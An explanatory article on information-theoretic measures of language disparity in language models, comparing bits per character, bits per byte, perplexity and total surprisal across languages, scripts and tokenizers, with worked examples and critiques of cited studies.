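# Information-theoretic measures of language disparity in language models, and whether equal information per token means equal treatment

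## How language models assign bits to text in different languages

A language model is a program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers can run the model over existing text and record the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. Information theory converts these probabilities into bits, with better predictions giving fewer bits. Researchers can then compare the bit counts for different languages to measure how unevenly the model handles them.

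Such a comparison needs only a model and some text, so nobody has to write exam questions in each language. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) note in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* that some languages have so few resources that no other evaluation is possible. The results are hard to interpret because a sentence and its translation differ in their number of letters, bytes and word pieces, and researchers disagree about which of these, if any, to divide the bits by. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, recommend measures per character or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word). *Apples to Apples?* (2026) rejects dividing by characters and defends using the total number of bits for a translated sentence. Poelman and de Lhoneux doubt that any current measure is comparable across all languages.

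### From probabilities to bits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability one quarter has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. A token with probability 0.9 has about 0.15 bits.

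Suppose the tokenizer splits the sentence "The cat slept." into four tokens. The probabilities below are invented, and all are powers of two to keep the sums easy.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| cat | 1/128 | 7 bits |
| slept | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| . | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Whole sentence | 1/65,536 | 16 bits |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the probability of the sentence, and adding the four surprisals gives its total surprisal. Both rows of arithmetic express the same fact, because logarithms turn products into sums. For a text *s* made of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

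total surprisal(*s*) = −log₂ P(*s*) = −Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Papers give this quantity several names. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, call it the surprisal of a sentence, and *Apples to Apples?* calls it sentence-level negative log-likelihood. The second paper uses natural logarithms, so its totals are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Changing the unit rescales every language's total by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between languages.

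### Why the sum is a code length

"Bits" here are ordinary computer bits. With arithmetic coding, a model can compress a text into a file whose size in bits is about equal to the text's total surprisal, and another copy of the model can restore the text exactly.

The coder represents the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. It divides that interval among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the share of the token that actually occurs. It then divides this narrower interval among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this for each later token. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate the procedure with the string "AIXI". A has probability 0.45 and takes the interval from 0 to 0.45. I has probability 0.6 after an A and narrows the interval to 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow it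 further, and seven binary digits, 0101010, are enough to identify the final interval. To decode, the receiver runs the same model, finds the token whose share contains the number, outputs that token and repeats.

The width of the final interval equals the probability of the text. For "The cat slept." the width shrinks from 1 to 1/16, then to 1/2,048, 1/32,768 and 1/65,536. Each binary digit halves the region that a number can lie in, so identifying an interval of width 1/65,536 takes about 16 digits. It can take slightly more, since the interval may straddle a boundary between binary fractions. Delétang and colleagues give the length as the total surprisal, rounded up, plus one bit, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) allows for an overhead of two bits. For all but short documents this overhead is negligible, and researchers usually leave it out.

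Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, computed the ideal code length of recent text under 80 models as a percentage of the text's uncompressed size. They used text published around July 2026 to reduce the chance that it was in the models' training data. For Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, the figure was 7.46% on news (about 0.6 bits for each 8-bit byte), 9.17% on English fiction and 3.16% on C++ code, which is far more repetitive. On scientific papers, the figure for Qwen3-8B-Base was 1.7 percentage points lower between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a document than in the second kilobyte. A bit count therefore depends on the text, the model and the preceding context, and a sentence tested alone will usually need more bits than the same sentence late in an article.

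These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver must already have. When Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte of English Wikipedia with Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, the text shrank to 8.9% of its original size, but counting the parameters at two bytes each raised the total to 1,408.9%. Leaving out the model's size matters little for comparing languages when the same model compresses both, or when two models of equal size are used, because the model then adds the same number of bytes to each total.

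The link to compression also explains why bit counts follow training so closely. Developers train language models to lower the average surprisal of the training text, and Delétang and colleagues point out that this is the same as training for maximum compression. Training therefore directly lowers the bit counts of languages that make up much of the training text.

### How tokenizers build a vocabulary

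Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with the smallest units, counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the ten-letter corpus A B D C A B E C A B. The most common pair is A B, so the algorithm adds AB to the vocabulary, and the corpus shrinks to seven tokens. The most common pair is then C AB, so the algorithm adds CAB, and the corpus shrinks to five. Real tokenizers repeat this step until they have 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. To tokenize new text, they apply the stored merges in the order they learned them.

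The count covers the whole corpus, so it favours languages with more text. Suppose English supplies 90% of the corpus and another language 1%. A pair that makes up one in 1,000 neighbouring pairs in the smaller language accounts for one in 100,000 overall. An English pair that is fifty times rarer within English, at one in 50,000, accounts for about one in 56,000 overall, so it is merged first. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the vocabulary is limited, choosing by frequency prioritises word pieces useful to the best-represented languages, often at the expense of those that other languages need. Languages common in the corpus end up with long tokens, often whole words, while rare ones end up with fragments.

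Even text in a large European language can take many more tokens than its English translation. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a 16-word sentence from a Spanish recipe takes 33 tokens, while its 14-word English translation takes 18. The tokenizer splits *hondo*, "deep", into *h* and *ondo*. Newer vocabularies have narrowed some of these differences. A request in French for a train ticket to Tokyo takes 19 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and 15 with GPT-5's, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*.

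A word can have the same number of bits however many tokens it is split into. If a model gives *hondo* a probability of 1/64 as a single token, the word has 6 bits. If the tokenizer splits it, and the model gives *h* a probability of 1/16 and then *ondo* a probability of 1/4, the word still has 4 + 2 = 6 bits. In practice the two totals differ, because a model trained on fragments learns from a different sequence. Mielke and colleagues saw this in 2019 when they trained recurrent networks on European Parliament proceedings with varying numbers of tokenizer merges. English text took the fewest bits when the number of merges was 0.8 times the number of distinct words in the corpus. The best ratio was 0.2 for Estonian and 0.9 for Italian and Portuguese, although tuning it did not change their overall results much.

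A vocabulary that contains *new* also contains *n*, *e* and *w*, so the same string can be segmented in several ways. Its full probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these segmentations. Mielke and colleagues score only the segmentation that the tokenizer produces, so their totals are upper bounds on the string's true surprisal.

### Bytes and scripts

The smallest units in most modern tokenizers are bytes. Computers usually convert characters to bytes using UTF-8, an encoding defined in *RFC 3629* (Yergeau, 2003), which gives each character between one and four bytes. The basic Latin letters used in English take one byte. Arabic letters and accented Latin letters such as ñ take two, and Chinese characters take three. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, also takes three bytes per character, but Shani and colleagues note that what a reader sees as one written unit may be a consonant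 plus one or more attached signs, with three bytes for each.

| Language | Word | Characters | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 5 | 5 |
| Arabic | ماء | 3 | 6 |
| Chinese | 水 | 1 | 3 |
| Hindi | पानी | 4 | 12 |

The Chinese word is the shortest in both characters and bytes. The Hindi word has the most bytes, though it has fewer characters than the English one. These differences are unrelated to how predictable the word is, but they affect the tokenizer. An English letter enters byte-pair encoding as one unit, whereas a Devanagari character enters as three and needs two merges to become a single token. If the training corpus has too little Hindi for the tokenizer to learn those merges, the model has to read and predict parts of characters.

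### Parallel text and the two settings

Bit counts for unrelated texts are weak evidence of differences between languages. Tan and colleagues report separate compression rates for English encyclopedia articles and for a mixture of articles in other languages. Gemma-4-31B compresses the non-English articles better, to 6.09% of their size against 6.98% for the English ones. OLMo-3-32B, a model of about the same size, compresses the English articles better, to 7.71% against 9.24% for the non-English ones. The articles cover different topics, many of the non-English ones probably start from a larger byte count because of their script, and the two models had different training data. These differences cancel when Tan and colleagues use the rates to rank models on the same text, but not when the rates are compared between languages.

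To hold content fixed, researchers use parallel text, in which each sentence is aligned with its translations in other languages. Mielke and colleagues reason that if a sentence has a higher surprisal than its translation, either it contains more information or the model predicted it less well. If the translators neither added nor removed anything, the model must have predicted the sentence less well.

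The usual test set is FLORES-200, which the No Language Left Behind team published in 2022 as a benchmark for machine translation. It contains the same sentences, professionally translated, in more than 200 languages. Larger parallel collections cover fewer languages. The European Parliament proceedings exist in 21 languages and a United Nations corpus in six. Mielke and colleagues used Bible translations in 62. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights exists in more than 500 languages but is much too short to train a model on.

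Poelman and de Lhoneux distinguish two settings for these comparisons. In one, a single multilingual model processes every language, and the bits indicate how well it has learned each of them. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) uses this setting to compare Chinese and Western models on FLORES+, a later version of the same benchmark. This setting is closest to what users experience, since they all use the same system. But the languages share one vocabulary and usually have very unequal amounts of training text, so a gap may mainly reflect the developer's choice of data.

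In the other setting, researchers train a separate model for each language, keeping the models as alike as possible, and compare how hard the languages are to model. *Apples to Apples?* trains 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. Each model is trained on one language's side of a parallel corpus with about 20 million words per language, so unequal training data cannot explain the differences between languages. However, each result now comes from a different model with a different tokenizer. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects that, even with parallel text, this compares different distributions that are segmented in different ways. Poelman and de Lhoneux share the concern, and consider comparisons within one multilingual model somewhat safer because that model has learned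 from all the languages together.

### What a gap in bits can come from

Suppose a multilingual model assigns 16 bits to "The cat slept." and 24 bits to its translation. The translation may need more bits because the language's grammar requires speakers to state the cat's sex, or how they know that it slept. The writing system may also contribute if it allows the same word to be written in several forms, as Arabic and Hebrew do by making vowel marks optional. The tokenizer may split the words into fragments that are hard to learn from, or the training data may contain little of the language. The model may also be too small. Tan and colleagues found that the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1 compresses non-English encyclopedia articles to 18.95% of their original size and English ones to 10.53%. The 7-billion-parameter version compresses them to 9.09% and 8.00%, which closes most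 of the gap.

To judge whether a model serves two groups of speakers equally well, a reader needs to know which of these causes a given number reflects, and that depends on the measure. The number of bits per character or byte depends partly on the script, and the number per token depends partly on the tokenizer. Dividing by tokens can also hide a difference between languages. The English sentence has 16 bits and four tokens, so if the translation has 24 bits and six tokens, both come to 4 bits per token even though the translation takes 50% more bits in total.

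## Bits per character, bits per byte and perplexity across languages

To compare texts of different lengths, researchers usually divide each text's total surprisal, in bits, by its length. Of the common measures, bits per character (BPC) uses length in characters, bits per byte (BPB) uses UTF-8 bytes, and perplexity uses tokens. All three start from the same total, so if they rank the same translations differently under the same model, the difference comes entirely from the unit of length.

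### The formulas

For a text with a total surprisal of S bits and a length of c characters, b bytes or n tokens:

BPC = S / c

BPB = S / b

perplexity = 2^(S / n)

S / n is the information per token. Perplexity increases with it, so both rank languages in the same order. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to 4 bits per token, the surprisal of one choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for bits per character, bits per byte and perplexity.

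Training software usually reports the average surprisal per token in nats. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts this to BPB by dividing by ln 2, which turns nats into bits, and multiplying by the number of tokens per byte. According to *Apples to Apples?*, BPB comes from a 2020 paper on the Pile, a training corpus, whose creators wanted a measure that did not depend on the tokenizer and found the meaning of "character" ambiguous in Unicode. For example, the Hindi word for water, पानी, has four Unicode characters, but a Hindi reader sees two written units, and counting those instead doubles the word's BPC.

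Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (2023) uses as a score for language models, has a different numerator. At each position, the researcher sorts the whole vocabulary by the probability the model gives it and notes the rank of the token that actually comes next:

MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/rankᵢ

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. If the four tokens of "The cat slept." rank 4th, 20th, 5th and 1st, the MRR is (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.2 + 1) / 4 = 0.375. MRR tends to fall as the vocabulary grows, because more tokens can rank above the right one.

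Suppose "The cat slept." and its translation each have a total surprisal of 16 bits. The translation has eight characters of three bytes each. The tokenizer splits it into eight tokens, of which four rank 1st and four rank 4th.

| | English | Translation | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 16 bits | 16 bits | equal |
| Characters | 14 | 8 | |
| Bytes | 14 | 24 | |
| Tokens | 4 | 8 | |
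| BPC | 1.14 | 2.00 | English |
| BPB | 1.14 | 0.67 | translation |
| Perplexity | 16 | 4 | translation |
| MRR | 0.375 | 0.625 | translation |

A different tokenizer could reverse the perplexity result. If it split the translation into two tokens and the total stayed at 16 bits, the translation would have 8 bits per token and a perplexity of 256.

### Spelling and the character count

Bits per character (BPC) depends on how many letters a language uses to spell a sound. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the word for a coup, which is *puč* in Czech and *Putsch* in German. Czech spells the final consonant with one letter and German with four. If a model gives each word 12 bits in the same context, the Czech word has 4 bits per character and the German word has 2. Switching to bytes narrows the gap but doesn't close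 it. The letter *č* takes two bytes, so the Czech word has 3 bits per byte and the German word still has 2.

The effect is large enough to change how languages rank on real text. Cotterell and colleagues trained a separate character-level model for each of 21 languages on the European Parliament proceedings. English ranked in the middle by BPC, which surprised them because researchers often tune new models only on English. French looked easier than English, at 0.78 bits per character against 0.85, but the French text needed about 8% more bits in total. Its average is lower because those bits are spread over 4.9 million characters, compared with 4.1 million for English.

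Cotterell and colleagues point out that counting speech sounds instead of letters would not solve the problem. Many languages have sounds that are predictable from the rest of the word, and each of these raises the count by one while adding almost no bits.

### The byte premium

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define a language's byte premium as the number of UTF-8 bytes that a text takes in that language, divided by the number for the same text in English. They introduced it to compare the sizes of training sets. Georgian has a byte premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

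The same ratio gives the distortion in BPB. If a model assigns the same total surprisal to a text in two languages, the language that takes twice as many bytes has half the BPB. The last column below applies this to premiums that Arnett and colleagues computed from a large collection of translated text segments.

| Language | Script | Byte premium | BPB at equal total surprisal, if English has 1.00 |
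|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | Burmese | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| Georgian | Georgian | 4.34 | 0.23 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 1.82 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | Latin | 1.08 | 0.92 |

Some individual values look noisy. For example, Irish has a premium of 1.97, while Scottish Gaelic, a closely related language written in the same alphabet, has 0.99. The overall pattern is more reliable, since premiums from this collection correlate at 0.92 with those from FLORES-200 and from Bible translations.

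The premium depends on how many bytes each character takes and how many characters the language needs for the same content. Japanese and Burmese characters both take three bytes, so dividing the premiums by three suggests that Japanese needs roughly 0.44 characters for each English one and Burmese roughly 1.7. At equal total surprisal, Japanese would therefore have more than twice the BPC of English but a lower BPB, while Burmese would look easier than English on both measures.

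Many of the extra bytes carry almost no information. Every Devanagari character starts with the same byte, and its second byte takes one of only two values. Once the script is clear from context, a model can mostly predict each character's first two bytes, so nearly all of the surprisal falls on the third, but BPB divides by all three. Compression reduces the imbalance for the same reason. When Arnett and colleagues compressed FLORES-200 with gzip, a general-purpose compression program, a premium of 4.0 shrank to about 1.7.

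Models that read raw bytes have the same problem. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tests such a model on Wikipedia articles in six languages and cautions that the level of each language's BPB curve partly reflects how UTF-8 encodes the text.

Within one language, the byte count of a test text is fixed, so BPB is much safer than perplexity for comparing models. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compares models trained on a single South Indian language with one trained on four. On Telugu, the multilingual model has the better perplexity, 39.70 against 42.34, but the worse BPB, 0.409 against 0.373. These figures imply about 13 bytes per token for the multilingual tokenizer and 14.5 for the Telugu one. The multilingual model makes more predictions, each slightly easier, and needs about 10% more bits for the same text.

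The Telugu figures would mislead anyone who set them beside English ones. In the compression tests by Tan and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B needed about 0.6 bits per byte on English news, so 0.373 looks excellent. But Telugu has a byte premium of 2.62, and 0.373 bits per Telugu byte amounts to nearly 1 bit per byte of equivalent English. (The two test texts also differ, so even the adjusted comparison is rough.)

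### Token counts in a language the model does not know

Perplexity can make an unfamiliar language look easier than the one the model was built for. *Apples to Apples?* shows this with GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English text, using sentences from FLORES-200. The tokens per sentence below are the total surprisal divided by the average surprisal per token.

| Language | Perplexity | MRR | Tokens per sentence (approx.) | Total surprisal per sentence |
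|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 0.43 | 25 | 143 bits |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 0.36 | 80 | 401 bits |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 0.44 | 100 | 362 bits |
| Russian | 9.45 | 0.51 | 110 | 359 bits |

Russian has the best perplexity and the best MRR, but GPT-2 does no better than chance at distinguishing grammatical Russian sentences from ungrammatical ones. When two sentences differed in one point of grammar, the model gave the grammatical one the higher probability 97% of the time in English and 43% of the time in Russian, where random guessing would score 50%.

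GPT-2's vocabulary has few long Cyrillic tokens, so the tokenizer cuts Russian into letters or parts of letters. Many of these tokens are easy to predict without knowing Russian. The first byte of a Russian letter, for example, takes one of two values. These easy predictions lower the average bits per token, but the Russian sentence has so many tokens that it still needs two and a half times as many bits as its English version.

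### Fifty models in ten languages

These are single cases, but the first experiment in *Apples to Apples?* tests how far the denominators determine rankings in general. It uses the 50 small models described earlier, which cover ten languages and five vocabulary sizes.

Chinese came last under both BPC and BPB because it uses the fewest characters and bytes for the same content, so its total bits are divided by the smallest numbers. Under perplexity and MRR, the ranking depended largely on vocabulary size, with small-vocabulary models scoring best regardless of language. A small vocabulary splits text into more tokens, which lowers perplexity, and leaves fewer candidates for the top rank, which raises MRR. Six larger models, trained on about 400 million words each of Chinese, English and Arabic, showed the same pattern.

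The paper then uses Spearman's ρ to correlate each measure with the count in its denominator. Spearman's ρ compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). For BPC and BPB, the paper first averages over the five vocabulary sizes, which leaves ten data points.

| Measure | Correlated with | ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPC | characters | −0.81 | 0.008 |
| BPB | bytes | −0.94 | < 0.001 |
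| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 | < 0.001 |
| MRR | tokens | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| Total surprisal | characters | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| Total surprisal | bytes | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Total surprisal | tokens | −0.19 | 0.19 |

The strong correlations are partly arithmetic. If all ten languages had the same total surprisal, BPC would correlate with the number of characters at −1, however good or bad the models were. Values close to −1 indicate that the languages differ much more in length than in total bits. This is still a serious problem for BPC and BPB, because one could predict most of the ranking from the lengths of the ten translations alone.

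*Apples to Apples?* also takes the weak correlations in the last three rows as evidence that total surprisal is largely free of such bias. This inference is much less secure, because with ten languages a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate bias would normally go undetected. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around −0.38 runs from about −0.8 to 0.3, and the one around 0.14 from about −0.5 to 0.7. The token correlation uses all 50 models, but these come in groups of five that share a language and a training text, so they amount to fewer than 50 independent observations. The paper argues that ten languages are enough because the other measures gave significant results. Ten languages are enough to detect a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, but too few to detect one of 0.4.

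The same intervals are evidence against dividing by length. If every character carried about the same amount of information in every language, longer translations would need proportionally more bits, and the correlation between total surprisal and number of characters would be close to 1. The interval for characters ends near 0.3, which makes this very unlikely for these ten languages. The result for bytes is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

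Rankings by total surprisal also changed more between test sets than rankings by the other measures did. The paper treats this as a merit, arguing that the other rankings are stable only because scripts and tokenizers stay the same across test sets. That explains their stability, but it doesn't show that the changes under total surprisal reflect real differences in skill. If several languages have nearly equal totals, small differences between test sets would be enough to reorder them.

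### Multilingual models

In its third experiment, *Apples to Apples?* tests for the same distortions in nine multilingual models, using Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian sentences from FLORES-200. The most informative of these models is BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with documented training data. According to the paper, that data is 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese, under 1% Arabic and 0% Russian, so a good measure should rank the languages in that order.

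Russian came first under perplexity and information per token in both BLOOM models tested (1.1 and 7.1 billion parameters). Chinese came last under BPC and BPB, although it had the second-largest share of training data among the four languages. Only total surprisal reproduced the expected order. The paper reports the same pattern for XGLM and mGPT, two other multilingual models with documented data.

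This is better evidence for total surprisal than the weak correlations in the first experiment, because it compares each measure with something outside the measure. Four languages can appear in 24 orders, so a match is unlikely to be luck, but the two BLOOM models share their data and tokenizer, so they are little more than one test. For the Llama, Qwen and Teuken models, whose developers have not published full data shares, the paper checks only whether the dominant language comes first. The expected order also assumes that more training text means better predictions, which is reasonable when one language has 31% of the data and another has none, but less so when two shares are close.

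Poelman and de Lhoneux had found that different measures rank languages differently for the same model and text, and saw this as a reason to distrust all of them. The BLOOM results suggest a narrower explanation, at least for BPC, BPB and perplexity, which is that each errs in the direction expected from its denominator.

### One language in two scripts

In any comparison of two languages, one may simply be harder than the other. Comparing the same language in two scripts removes most of this doubt, because the words and grammar stay the same.

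Dixit and Dixit (2026) tried to run this test in *The Script Tax* and reported that BPC rises by 20% to 47% in the script that the tokenizer splits more finely. Their method does not support the result. They don't name the language or the scripts, or give the number of sentences. Their two models, mBERT and XLM-R, fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so their scores don't add up to the total surprisal of a text. Converting the text to the other script and back changed the equivalent of 31 characters in every 100, so the two versions did not contain the same text. The BPC values run from 8 to 18, while picking at random from the roughly 130,000 characters in Unicode would give about 17.

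Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a program can convert one to the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Latin versions of 300 Serbian sentences from FLORES+ to study the internal workings of Google's Gemma 3 models. The same sentence can take a different number of tokens in each script. The paper did not compare surprisal, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the Cyrillic version takes 15% more tokens, both versions have the same total surprisal, and the Latin one has 4 bits per token. The Cyrillic version then has about 3.5 bits per token, and its perplexity is about 11 rather than 16. Its BPB is a little over half that of the Latin version, because Cyrillic letters take two bytes and most Latin ones take one. BPC is nearly the same for both, because the two alphabets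 correspond almost letter for letter.

That correspondence is unusual. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020) covers 12 languages. For each one, native speakers rewrote 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in Latin letters as they would normally type them. The project trained character-level models on each script and measured surprisal on matching sentences. For Sinhala, BPC was 1.95 in the native script and 2.00 in Latin letters, a difference of under 3%. But the Latin versions have about 20% more characters. Dividing both totals by the number of native characters gives 1.95 and 2.39, so the Latin text needed 23% more bits. For Gujarati, the gap was 5% by BPC and 29% in total bits. BPB would instead exaggerate the Sinhala gap, because native letters take three bytes each. The native text would have roughly 0.7 bits per byte and the Latin text 2.0.

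Sinhala takes more bits in Latin letters because people spell it in several ways when they type it that way, so the model has to predict the spelling as well as the word. The project also had to generate its Latin training text automatically, which added to the total. We therefore can't infer from the experiment what the two totals should have been. It does show that, in one case, BPC leaves out most of a real difference and BPB would exaggerate it.

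Perplexity exaggerates differences far more. In *Script Sensitivity*, Rajapakse and Weerasinghe (2026) tested 24 open models on 500 Sinhala sentences written in both the native script and Latin letters. For Pythia-410M, a small model trained mainly on English, perplexity was 2.58 in the native script and 1,245 in Latin letters. The median ratio of Latin to native perplexity across the models was 312. They conclude that models handle the Latin version drastically worse, and attribute this mainly to its near absence from training data.

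They do not report token counts, which could account for much of the ratio. Perplexities of 2.58 and 1,245 correspond to 1.4 and 10.3 bits per token. The tokenizer splits *uyanawa*, "cooks", into three tokens, which would take 31 bits at the average rate. The native spelling, උයනවා, has five characters and 15 bytes. If the tokenizer split it into single bytes, it would take about 21 bits at the average rate. The Latin spelling would then need one and a half times as many bits, even though its perplexity per token is hundreds of times higher.

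The comparison between models has the same weakness. Pythia-410M has the best native-script perplexity of the 24 models and Gemma-7B the worst, at 21.14. Rajapakse and Weerasinghe infer from this that a model's size has little to do with its competence in Sinhala. But Gemma's vocabulary is about five times as large as Pythia's, so its Sinhala tokens are probably longer and each one harder to predict. Without the token counts, the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better at Sinhala.

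### The case for characters and bytes

Shani and colleagues nonetheless recommend measures per character, per morpheme or per byte in their survey of why models perform unevenly across languages. Their main argument is that perplexity mixes the predictability of a text with the way the tokenizer cuts it. The number of characters in a text does not change with the tokenizer, so bits per character removes that source of variation. They also argue that many apparent differences between languages shrink once researchers control for encoding and segmentation, and a measure that varies with the tokenizer would obscure this.

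The argument holds for comparing two models on the same text, because both totals are divided by the same number of characters or bytes. BPC, BPB and total surprisal then give the same ranking, as in the Telugu example. The argument doesn't hold for comparisons between languages, where the number of characters also changes. *Apples to Apples?* therefore argues that the recommended measures replace a tokenizer bias with a writing-system bias, and its results for Chinese support this. Shani and colleagues partly concede this elsewhere in their survey, noting that byte premiums and differences between scripts distort BPC even after adjustment for bytes. One of the two works they cite for the recommendation, by Tsvetkov and Kipnis, in fact proposes information parity, a ratio of total surprisals that doesn't depend on character or byte counts.

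Neither paper tests the morpheme version. It would avoid spelling differences, since *puč* and *Putsch* are one morpheme each. But it needs a reliable way to split words into morphemes in every language, and translations also differ in how many morphemes they have. A language that marks the plural on the noun, the adjective and the verb has more morphemes to divide by than one that marks it once, and the repeated markers are often easy to predict.

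A researcher could correct BPB by multiplying each language's score by its byte premium. On a parallel text, the translation's byte count then cancels, which leaves the translation's total surprisal divided by the byte count of the English version. That divisor is the same for every language, so the corrected scores rank languages by total surprisal.

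## Counting total bits for the same content

Besides BPB corrected for the byte premium, several measures compare languages by total surprisal. Bits per English character (BPEC) divides each total by the length of the English version, and information parity (IP) divides the English total by the translation's total. A third method uses regression to estimate a difficulty score for each language from the total surprisal of individual sentences. All three assume that translators neither add nor remove information.

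### Bits per English character

Cotterell and colleagues proposed BPEC in 2018 as a fairer alternative to BPC. If a text has a total surprisal of S_L bits in language L, and its English version has c_E characters, then

BPEC_L = S_L / c_E

(The original formula adds one to the character count for the symbol that marks the end of a text.) At 12 bits each, the Czech *puč* and the German *Putsch* now both score 12 / 4 = 3, because both totals are divided by the four letters of the English word *coup*.

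Dividing by the number of English characters, rather than another language's, does not affect the ranking. The Spanish text in the European Parliament corpus has about 4.6 million characters and the English text about 4.1 million, so dividing by Spanish characters would multiply every score by roughly 0.89. English would drop from 0.85 to 0.76 and Finnish from 1.05 to 0.94, but Finnish would still need 24% more bits than English. This holds only if researchers total the bits and the characters over the whole corpus before dividing, as Cotterell and colleagues do.

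The division only makes scores independent of the length of the test text, so it isn't essential either. Poelman and de Lhoneux cite a 2022 paper by Wan that skips it and reports the total bits for an entire test set, which also works when sentences don't align one to one.

More importantly, the model must predict every character. Older models often replaced rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, which takes few bits to predict. A language with many word forms has more rare words, so this replacement would have saved it more bits. Cotterell and colleagues therefore used only models that can spell out any word.

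### Inflection in 21 European languages

Cotterell and colleagues computed BPEC for their 21 character-level neural networks and for n-gram models, which predict from counts of short sequences. The table gives the neural networks' scores for nine of the languages. The second column is the number of grammatical categories, such as "third person singular present", that each language marks by changing the form of a word.

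| Language | Inflectional categories | BPEC, original text | BPEC, dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Danish | 15 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 71 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| French | 30 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Lithuanian | 152 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Czech | 195 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Hungarian | 94 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

Hungarian needs 28% more bits than English, and English moves from the middle of the ranking by BPC to the top by BPEC. Cotterell and colleagues count this change in BPEC's favour, but the argument is weak because it judges the measure by whether it gives the expected answer. The better argument is that BPEC doesn't depend on spelling conventions.

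Across the 21 languages, BPEC correlated with the number of inflectional categories (Spearman's ρ = 0.59, p < 0.005). To test whether inflection was responsible, Cotterell and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form (lemmatization) and retrained the models, still dividing by the length of the original English text. The correlation disappeared (ρ = −0.13, p ≈ 0.56), and the standard deviation of BPEC across languages fell from 0.065 to 0.039. Finnish went from 24% more bits than English to 5% fewer.

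Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because Finnish expresses with case endings much of what English expresses with prepositions. "In the house" is *talossa*, which lemmatization reduces to *talo*, "house", while the English phrase keeps its preposition. Lemmatized Finnish text therefore keeps less of the original content than lemmatized English text. The experiment does show that many of the extra bits are in the endings, but it can't show whether the endings carry extra information or are predictable in principle and the models failed to predict them. Cotterell and colleagues left that question open.

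### Estimating difficulty when translations are missing

Comparing totals requires every sentence to exist in every language, which rules out a lot of text. When Mielke and colleagues cleaned the European Parliament corpus in 2019, only 14% of the paragraphs existed in all 21 languages. They developed a regression that can use the incomplete ones as well. If y_ij is the surprisal in bits of sentence i in language j, the regression assumes that

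y_ij = n_i × exp(d_j) × exp(ε_ij)

The first factor, n_i, is the size of sentence i's content, which is the same in every language. The second depends only on the language's difficulty, d. The sentence takes n_i bits in a language with d = 0 and about 1.5 times as many in a language with d = 0.41, because exp(0.41) ≈ 1.5. The last factor is random noise from the translator's choice of words. The regression estimates all the sizes and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed surprisals most probable.

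The invented example below has three sentences in English and two other languages, X and Y. To keep the arithmetic simple, it has no noise.

| | English | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | missing | 24 bits | 20 bits |
| Sentence 2 | 40 bits | 60 bits | 50 bits |
| Sentence 3 | 80 bits | missing | 100 bits |
| Average of available sentences | 60 bits | 42 bits | 56.7 bits |

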